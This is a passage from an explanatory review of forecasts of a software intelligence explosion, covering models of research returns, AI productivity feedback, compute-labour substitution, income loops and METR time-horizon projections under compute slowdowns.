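*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates what happens once AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much research labour. Compute stays constant. They ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Three of these inputs matter most.

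| Input | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2–32× | 8× | Surveys of researchers, a simple economic model |
| r at the start | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 | Data on computer vision, with five adjustments |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limit | 10⁶–10¹⁶ | 10¹¹ | Comparison with human learning |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than 900-fold because researchers duplicate each other's work and have no additional compute for experiments. When asked directly, five AI researchers expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of all progress to software, so they convert this mean to a tenfold speed-up of software alone. When the same researchers considered each source separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold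 speed-up, while an economic formula gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The value of r depends even more on judgment. They started from 1.4, the estimate for computer vision, and raised it to about 4 to account for post-training and the greater capability of AI researchers. They then lowered it to 1.2 because hardware is fixed and easy gains gradually run out. The result is close to the starting value only because these large adjustments nearly cancel out.

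Most estimates of r are based on how much compute it takes to train a model, but the size of the AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden calculate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four, so r could be only half as large as these estimates suggest. When they count only the gains that let more copies run on the same chips, they estimate that r is between 1 and 2.

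To estimate the room for improvement, they assume that the first fully automated research system takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, so software could become roughly 10,000 times as efficient just by learning as well as people do. They expect considerably larger gains to be possible, since people see little data and spend much of their time on things unrelated to AI research. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has completed a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit.

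The result was a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate, including gains from both growing compute and improving software. Three such years equal six years of progress in software alone.

The initial speed-up explains these numbers almost by itself. If software progress stayed at its starting pace for a year, a speed-up of more than sixfold would be enough for three years of progress. Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so the chance of exceeding sixfold is 60%. The chance of a speed-up of more than 20-fold, enough for ten years of progress, is 17%. Before rounding, the full simulation gave 57% and 18%. At the median values, each doubling of software initially takes only about 3% less time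 than the one before. The headline result therefore depends more on how fast AI could do research on the first day than on whether r exceeds 1.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their inputs are guesses. They list "garbage in, garbage out" among the model's limitations and have little faith in the specific numbers. They defend a looser conclusion, that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamental change in how AI works. This conclusion also held when they added the time needed to retrain models, and when they let AI's contribution build up gradually. They point out that in reality compute would probably keep growing, which would add to the progress.

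This is a reasonable defence of the model's structure, but it doesn't answer the objection about the inputs. Both variants kept the same range for the initial speed-up, the input that matters most. A threefold speed-up would produce only about a year and a half of progress in the first year unless r were well above 1. Davidson and Houlden also note that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an acceleration driven by software alone would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

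The 60% also applies only if full automation has already happened and nobody slows the research down for safety or legal reasons. In a pilot study by METR from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. Those forecasts are lower partly because they include the chance that full automation doesn't arrive in time.

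### How strong the feedback is today

AI does only part of AI research for now, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model adds to it. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

r × (increase in research input per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

They set r to 1, because they assume that efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year. For the last term they use the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index, 6.5 points for each natural-log unit of efficiency. Each extra point must therefore increase research input by at least

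1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15, or about 15%.

If a model scores one point higher than its predecessor, raising the score by another point with the same training compute requires training to be about 15% more efficient. With an r of 1, that improvement takes about 15% more research. Progress can keep speeding up only if the first one-point gain makes research at least that much more productive.

To see how today's models compare, the researchers looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its Claude Code programming tool, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 found no clear productivity gain from AI. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

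ln 4 / 16 = 1.39 / 16 ≈ 0.09, or 9% per point.

That is below the threshold. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold. The table shows the same calculation for other evidence that Cunningham and colleagues cite, although the periods don't match exactly.

| Evidence | Reported gain | Gain per ECI point over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey of technical workers | 1.4–2× | 2–4% |
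| Survey of Anthropic's engineers | 4× | 9% |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to spring 2026 | 8× | 13% |
| Gain needed for a self-sustaining acceleration | 12× | 15% |

Most of these figures probably overstate the effect on research. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them, and more code doesn't mean proportionally more discoveries. Labour is also only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour contributes in proportion to that share, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity increases research input only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

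The threshold could also be wrong, because it depends on r. If r were 1.8 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to a gain of 9% per point. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r based on research papers was 1.89. If r were 0.83, as in computer chess, the threshold would rise to about 19%. The calibration is therefore better evidence that the feedback was still fairly weak than that it was below any exact limit.

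Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 improved research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points includes early models that helped very little, so the latest points may be worth more than 9%. For example, if the last four points took the gain from twofold to fourfold, each was worth 17%, which is above the threshold. No published data show whether this happened.

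Other evidence suggests the feedback is strengthening. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI expects AI labour to be valuable, but it doesn't show how much that labour helps its research. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which also fits a rising return. But a return can rise a lot and still be too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

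### Why more AI workers may not be enough

The standard equation measures research input as a single quantity. Tadepalli points out that this makes quality and quantity interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It would also mean that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one. He therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In his model, progress depends on how much research AI can do per unit of compute (efficiency) and what share of the tasks it can do (capability).

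If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the tasks left to people hold everything up. With unlimited AI labour, the most research a company can do is

human research capacity / (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ (sigma) describes how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a lack of work on others. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour then makes research at most 6 times as productive as people working alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times.

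If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Efficiency gains are needed to enlarge the AI workforce, much as population growth enlarges the human one. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two determines the long-run outcome.

In his paper, Tadepalli uses "effective compute" to mean the supply of AI research labour, that is, the number of researchers that a fixed stock of chips can replace. He does not use it to mean training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

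Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, his estimate of r based on laboratory staff is 1.07, so doubling cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed. Leaving out the one source that counts only gains independent of scale would raise the estimate to about 1.26.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do until then. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more training compute. Together these estimates give a return of 3.45, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research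 raises the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold.

This second number is less secure than it looks, because the estimate of how much work lies in long tasks comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task over an hour lowers the return to about 1.4. Assuming that work on one task can't make up for another at all (σ = 0) lowers it by about as much, and making both changes lowers it to about 0.5. However, the calculation depends on how fast horizons grow, not how long they are, so it would still hold if horizons were much shorter for real research than for METR's tasks, provided they grew at the same rate.

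To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from their plausible ranges. In 56% of the sets, the efficiency return exceeded 1. The capability return did so in 85%, but both did in only 49%. Tadepalli himself says that this 49% isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. He chose the ranges to cover published estimates, so widening one would change the share without any new evidence about AI. The data describe past research, mostly by people, and the model leaves out experimental compute. If AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count that only as a gain in efficiency, although some forecasters expect such judgment to drive much of the acceleration.

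His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Better data on how quickly AI efficiency is growing would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better data on any other input.

Tadepalli's borderline result is compatible with the weaker feedback that Cunningham and colleagues found, because the feedback could be too weak today and still pass the threshold later. Cunningham and colleagues compared AI's current contribution with what a self-sustaining acceleration would require now. Tadepalli asked whether the feedback would eventually become strong enough if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent rate.

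### When AI runs out of easy improvements

In 2026, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty proposed an apple-picking model of AI research, in which improvements are apples hanging at different heights and each AI model can reach only so high. Many copies of a model can quickly pick the apples within reach, but then they find almost nothing more. Only a more capable model can reach the next apples. Progress keeps accelerating only if the improvements already found make the next model capable enough to reach an even larger number of apples.

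METR found this pattern when it had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that outside contributors had already worked on. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their returns diminished much faster than people's. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' performance roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, including the compute for experiments.

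If this is typical, running more copies of today's models will soon stop helping. But the evidence comes from one task, and METR drew the agents' curve from a single run. The model's abilities also stayed fixed, whereas the argument for acceleration assumes that each generation improves the next. The experiment therefore casts doubt on whether more copies alone would produce acceleration, but it doesn't show how much more a better model would find.

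The apple-picking model also changes the importance of Tadepalli's two conditions. Efficiency is usually the obstacle in his results because he treats AI labour as scarce, whereas Cunningham and Shetty treat it as abundant. If they are right, cheaper AI labour adds little, and the pace of progress depends mainly on how quickly new models become able to do harder research.

AI's uneven abilities could also end an acceleration early. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process whose total compute is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts use the same amount of compute at first, reducing one to zero would only double overall efficiency. Some methods also have a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. In such cases, AI speeds up progress only temporarily unless it learns to improve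 the remaining parts too.

They expect AI to help most with work that takes little compute to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take expensive training runs to test. An acceleration might therefore improve programming, mathematics and benchmark scores long before it improved AI's judgment in less structured work. But these gains could spread, because an AI system used only to raise its benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything else.

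## Does a limited supply of compute stop that feedback?

The threshold of r = 1 assumes that research input doubles whenever AI labour doubles. But AI research also needs experiments, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't double its experiments just by doubling its researchers. If every idea needs a test in a large training run, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. If they need only fewer or smaller tests, the feedback can continue on the chips they have. The evidence is too weak to decide between these cases. However, compute is unlikely to stay fixed, and income from AI can pay for more of it.

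### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if a shortage of one limits what the other can do. Taxis and drivers are complements, since a firm with one car gains little from a tenth driver. Research labour and compute are partly substitutes and partly complements. A good researcher can save compute by working out in advance which ideas will fail, or by designing a small test that answers the same question as a large one. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, and it may take a large test to find out which.

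The usual formula for this has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

R is research input, K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human and AI), and w is the weight on compute. Compute and labour are complements if ρ (rho) is negative and substitutes if ρ is positive. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w). Many studies report σ = 1/(1 − ρ) instead of ρ, and σ is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

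Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, so R is also 1. If ρ is −0.2 and AI labour grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, which leaves

R = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2⁵ = 32.

Unlimited AI labour therefore raises research input only about 30-fold. The table shows the increase for other values of ρ, with compute fixed.

| Increase in research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
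|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× | 4.6× |
| 100× | 3.9× | 6.0× | 10× | 35× |
| 1,000× | 4.9× | 10× | 32× | 323× |
| 1 million× | 5.6× | 24× | 1,000× | 315,000× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | No limit | No limit |

The columns differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 50,000 with a million times the labour. Data from a period when labour and compute changed modestly relative to each other therefore provide little evidence about what abundant AI labour would do.

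A 30-fold increase in research input would still be enormous, although duplicated effort would reduce its effect. If λ is 0.5, efficiency would at first grow 5.7 times as fast. But the limit would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, because once labour is abundant, research input depends only on a fixed supply of compute, and progress slows as ideas become harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for an acceleration on fixed compute. If labour and compute are substitutes, r must exceed 1, as before. If they are complements, ideas must get easier to find as efficiency improves. Whitfill and Wu find the second condition implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce the same acceleration without AI.

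At ρ = 0, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of about two thirds, which leaves about one third for labour, so r would have to exceed about 3. Among the earlier estimates for different kinds of software, only the poorly supported one for SAT solvers is that high.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories responded as compute became cheaper. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. How much more depends on how well compute can replace labour:

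log(compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute).

The data consisted of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Compute prices were the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

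The basic model gives a σ of 2.58, which is close to the ρ = 0.6 column of the table. When wages double relative to the price of compute, laboratories use about six times as much compute per employee. On this evidence, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips would not stop the feedback.

Their other model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its leading model:

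frontier experiments = x × experimental compute / training compute.

Here x describes how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as one at full size, x is 1,000. This model's estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the margin of error includes zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra AI researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

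The answers differ because the price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages, while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages as AI models grew. In both models, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they were using compute in place of labour if compute was getting cheaper, but that they couldn't do without experiments if experiments were getting more expensive.

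The main weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experimental compute. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's analysis of the same year suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter by itself, because the estimate depends on changes over time. But keeping the ratio constant means that the number of frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate for these experiments could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also forces experimental and training compute to rise together, so the near-zero σ partly reflects how they built the data.

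The result for raw compute is not very stable either. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49. A different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89, which would make labour and compute weak complements, although the margin of error includes 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would limit the gain from unlimited labour to about 300-fold.

Whitfill and Wu have one argument for the frontier-experiment model. Accounting for the size of training runs changed σ a great deal, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But that test relies on the same assumed ratio, so it can't settle which model is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

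Like Ho and Whitfill, they propose experiments with randomly assigned resources, perhaps using AI models as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Their answers would show which input is scarcer now, but would be less useful for predicting what happens when AI labour has grown a thousandfold.

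### Better, smaller and cheaper experiments

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote both of the Forethought reports on a software intelligence explosion, doubts that compute would stop the feedback early. One reason is that the negative estimates of ρ in this debate come largely from studies of manufacturing and similar industries, which may be a poor guide to AI research. Those studies typically cover modest changes in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas AI labour could grow by orders of magnitude, giving a laboratory strong reason to reorganise its research around it. More capable researchers can also change how they work, which extra factory workers can't do to the same degree.

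The history of AI spending is also evidence against strongly negative values of ρ, at least for raw compute. Suppose a laboratory at first spends equal amounts on compute and labour, and its compute per researcher then grows 1,000-fold. Compute would become so abundant relative to labour that its share of a cost-minimising budget would fall to about 6% if ρ were −0.4, or to 20% if ρ were −0.2. But compute takes up most of the research budget at leading laboratories. Davidson finds this kind of argument persuasive and thinks ρ should be above −0.2 in the simple formula, so the 30-fold limit is near the pessimistic end of what he considers plausible for raw compute.

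AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by checking code for errors before a run starts, stopping runs that are clearly failing, and choosing tests that rule out several ideas at once. If they learned to extrapolate from tests a tenth as large, x would rise tenfold, and the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. This approach is limited because small tests are least informative about improvements that depend on scale.

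Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute that each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, researchers can train a test model of a given capability with half the compute, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to efficiency, so it no longer matters how well one can replace the other. The condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

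But this works only if researchers can keep testing models of the same capability. Suppose a laboratory uses 10 units of compute for its final training run and 90 for experiments, and a useful test needs 1% as much compute as the final run. It can run 900 tests. If efficiency doubles, it can repeat its old tests with half the compute and run 1,800 of them. However, its next final run also gets twice as much from its 10 units and produces a better model. A useful test for that model still needs 1% of the final run's compute, or 0.1 units, so the laboratory can again run only 900.

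Frontier experiments can become scarcer while experimental compute grows. In the earlier example, total research and development compute grows 2.5-fold a year and final training runs grow fivefold. The laboratory starts with enough experimental compute for nine full-size tests. Two years later, its experimental compute has roughly quadrupled but is enough for only one and a half such tests. Davidson guesses that the number of near-frontier experiments laboratories can run has fallen slightly over the past decade. Because these experiments have not become abundant the way raw compute has, the spending argument is much weaker against the frontier-experiment model.

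The strictest version of that model, in which researchers and frontier experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, is still hard to believe. It implies that a laboratory with OpenAI's chips but researchers who thought ten times more slowly would have no use for more compute, because its staff couldn't keep up with the experiments it could already run. In practice, the laboratory could run its tests at a larger scale or let software search through many model designs automatically. Real laboratories pay very high salaries for top researchers while their staff ask for more compute, which suggests that both inputs still help. It would be quite a coincidence if extra labour had helped until now and were about to become useless.

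Some research, such as making programs run faster, also depends much less on large tests than work on new model designs does. So a fixed supply of compute would probably slow some kinds of research well before others, and AI labour would shift towards work that needs fewer chips. The limit on compute would weaken the feedback but probably wouldn't stop it at once.

### Feedback through income and better chips

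The supply of compute can grow. A developer can earn more money from a more capable model and spend it on more chips to train better models and run more experiments. AI could also help engineers design better chips, so the same money buys more compute.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one economic model. In the model, several sectors do research, and progress in one can make research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in all of them. Growth keeps accelerating if the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

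In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. This shows that the feedback is explosive, but not what an economy could actually do. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Six years is only long enough to build about one round of new chip factories, so a real acceleration on that schedule would have to come mainly from software, better chip designs and factories that already exist or are under construction.

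A sector with high returns to research can add noticeably to the feedback even if AI does little of its work. As a rough example, if 5% automation of chip research means that each doubling of AI labour multiplies research input by 2^0.05, input rises by about 3.5%. With the r of 5 that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for transistor density up to 2014, this would eventually raise density by about 19%. The returns are probably lower today, and denser chips are not proportionally faster.

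Cunningham and colleagues, who use the framework of Davidson and colleagues, derive a condition for a single software sector whose compute and data grow with income. In simplified form, it is

software loop + income response × (training effect + research effect) > 1.

The software loop is, as in the fixed-compute case, the number of further doublings of efficiency that one doubling brings about through better AI researchers. The income response is how many times income doubles when effective compute doubles. The training effect is how many times effective compute doubles when training compute and data double. The research effect is how many times efficiency doubles when the compute used for experiments and AI researchers doubles. The condition assumes that purchases of compute and data grow in proportion to income.

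Suppose AI does all the research, r is 1, and labour has a weight of one third. Doubling a model's effective compute also doubles the research it can do on a given number of chips. The software loop is then 0.33, far too weak for acceleration on fixed compute. Ignoring data, the training effect is 1. The research effect is also 1, because the extra compute pays for both more experiments and more AI researchers. If the income response is 0.4, the total is

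0.33 + 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 1.13.

The software loop contributes 0.33, and the loops through training compute and research compute contribute 0.4 each. Together they total 1.13, which is above the threshold of 1, but removing any one of them would bring the total below it.

Recent growth suggests an income response of roughly 0.4. AI companies' revenue has about tripled each year, so if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the response is log 3 / log 15, or 0.41. If effective compute grew 50-fold instead, the response would be 0.28 and the total only 0.89. Even 0.41 may be too high, because revenue also grows when companies hire more salespeople or when customers learn to use existing models. These figures can't show whether the combined feedback would pass the threshold, but they show that growing compute could make up for a weak software loop.

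### Why these loops are slower, and what weakens them

Exceeding the threshold makes progress speed up, but not necessarily soon. A developer can use a better algorithm on its existing chips as soon as it has trained a new model. The loop through income takes longer, because the company has to sell the model's services, raise money, order chips and find somewhere to put them. That takes years if it requires new data centres or chip factories. Improvements that AI makes to chip design also arrive only with the next generation of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calibration, partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

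Investors can shorten the delay by paying for data centres before the revenue arrives, as they are doing now. The loop then depends on how much they expect AI to earn, and it can weaken quickly if results disappoint them. New orders would fall, although the chips already paid for would remain.

The income response is also likely to fall as AI companies grow. A company can triple its revenue by winning customers from competitors or taking over existing spending on software and labour, but the world economy can't grow that way. If AI adds a percentage point to world economic growth in a year when effective compute grows 15-fold, the income response for the whole economy is only about 0.004. The total in the example then falls from 1.13 to 0.34, and almost all of that 0.34 comes from software. The loop through income can therefore be strong while AI's share of the economy is small, but become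 much weaker once that share stops rising, unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster.

This requires broader abilities than the software loop does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A model that is excellent at optimising code but unreliable in most jobs could speed up software research without earning enough to sustain the growth of compute. If a shortage of compute then limited that research, the wider economy would do little to relieve the shortage.

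Physical limits weaken the loop even when money is available. If suppliers can't deliver enough memory, turbines or grid connections, part of any increase in spending only raises prices. In the example, suppose doubling a company's spending increases the compute it receives by only 50%. Each loop through income then shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.23, and the total falls to 0.8. A company expanding alone may not affect prices much, but several large companies competing for the same chips and power will.

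Local opposition has a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 US data-centre projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years. That total is small compared with the roughly $725 billion that the four largest buyers planned to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations have probably not weakened the loop much so far. Restrictions on releasing models could matter more, because a developer that can't sell its best model loses the income that would have paid for more compute, even though it can still use the model for its own research.

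## How quickly would AI improve if compute growth slowed?

Slower growth in compute would limit both the size of training runs and the number of experiments researchers can do. How much AI progress would slow depends on whether efficiency gains need more compute every year. If they do, and training compute grows 1.7-fold a year instead of fivefold, AI would improve at about a third of its earlier pace. If AI systems can keep finding improvements using the chips that laboratories already have, progress might hardly slow.

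### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker work out the less hopeful case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that METR's time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C),

where C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is a function that the data have to determine. Efficiency follows the Jones equation, with experimental compute as the only research input. The model therefore assumes that chips for experiments are always the scarce input and that extra labour, human or AI, adds nothing. This rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from the start.

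On a steady path, efficiency grows r times as fast as experimental compute, measured in doublings. If laboratories also keep dividing their chips between experiments and final training runs in the same proportions, both uses grow as fast as total R&D compute. The result is

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute,

where γ (gamma) is the number of times the horizon doubles when training compute doubles. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and r represents the better algorithms that come from more experiments. Both effects are proportional to the growth of compute, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the horizon does too.

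To estimate γ, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same training methods. They found a γ of about 0.45, which means that doubling training compute makes the horizon 37% longer. Ho and Whitfill estimated an r of 0.95 for OpenAI. With that value, each doubling of R&D compute brings 0.89 doublings of the horizon. METR's original trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months, would require compute to grow about 3.8-fold a year. This is close to the four- to fivefold growth that Epoch AI had reported for training runs.

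The test partly supports the model. A single slope accounts for 91% of the variation within the two families, or 95% after correcting for the fact that Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same text. But horizons levelled off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive. The historical trends also can't show that compute growth determines horizon growth in a fixed proportion, because compute, horizons and the number of researchers all rose steadily from 2019 to 2025. The fixed proportion comes from the model's assumptions.

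An appendix adds human researchers as a second input. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation seems to give staff the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute, but swapping the weights would only raise the figure to about 47%. The calculation also omits AI labour, which could make a much larger difference.

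### A slowdown from 2028

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker projected OpenAI's future compute from the company's forecast of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the compute each dollar buys would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 level. On this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

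If compute growth slows, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

A rough calculation shows why the delays are so long. A month of work is about 167 hours, and GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so reaching one month takes 6.2 more doublings. At seven months each, about four of them would come before 2028. If the remaining two take until 2033, each takes around 30 months, so growth is about a quarter as fast as before. Each doubling that remains when the slowdown begins therefore adds about two years of delay. The 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

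The delay grows if each doubling of compute helps less than the last, as the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. In a version of the model with these diminishing returns, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

Another simplification has the opposite effect. The model assumes that efficiency growth adjusts immediately when compute growth slows, because the adjustment takes only months when inputs are growing quickly. After a sharp slowdown, the adjustment could take years, so the delays would build up more gradually than the forecast implies.

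### The horizons measured in 2026

METR's measurements have since moved well ahead of the seven-month trend. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, the trend would have reached about five hours by the spring of 2026. METR measured horizons of 12 to 16 hours for leading models in 2026, although Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that the error bars are wide and growing. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which the old trend would not have reached until the spring of 2027. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart can no longer show precisely how fast the best models are improving.

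The forum post *METR Time Horizons* finds that the time horizons of recent models have doubled about every 3.5 months. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, compute would have had to double about twice as fast as before, and there is no sign that it did. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models. A change in method therefore seems to have increased the progress from a given growth in compute. Slower compute growth might still reduce progress proportionally, but progress would be starting from a faster pace.

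The starting pace matters because a slowdown in 2028 can't delay a milestone that AI has already reached. Horizons also vary widely with the type of work. Naam puts the 80% horizon for research tasks inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and at nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times faster.

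Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is around 20 times the figure for METR's tasks. An AI system may therefore handle a very large programming job and still fail at short pieces of ordinary research.

The table shows when different horizons would reach one month if they doubled every four months, roughly the recent pace on METR's tasks. In the last column, growth slows to a quarter of that pace at the start of 2028.

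| Horizon | Starting value | One month without a slowdown | One month with a slowdown from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, METR's tasks | 16 hours, spring 2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 |
| 80%, METR's tasks | 4 hours, spring 2026 | Early 2028 | Early 2028 |
| 80%, research tasks at OpenAI | 16 minutes, October 2026 | Late 2029 | 2035 |

The long delays in the original forecast almost disappear for METR's tasks but remain for real research. The last row may be too optimistic, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend from June to October. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's tasks may have changed as its staff gave AI harder work. Still, a slowdown in compute would matter most for messy work that AI can't yet do reliably.

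### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards, even without a shortage of chips. He argues that the methods behind recent progress will soon become much more expensive to scale up.

One of these methods is reinforcement learning, or practice by trial and error. Expanding it added little to total training compute while it used little compute compared with pre-training. If it uses a tenth as much, for example, a tenfold increase raises total training compute only 1.8-fold, but the next tenfold increase raises it 5.5-fold. Ord estimated in 2026 that developers had room for about one tenfold increase before reinforcement learning caught up with pre-training, and could manage perhaps one more after that. At the fastest growth reported in 2025, tenfold every four months, developers would complete both increases in eight months.

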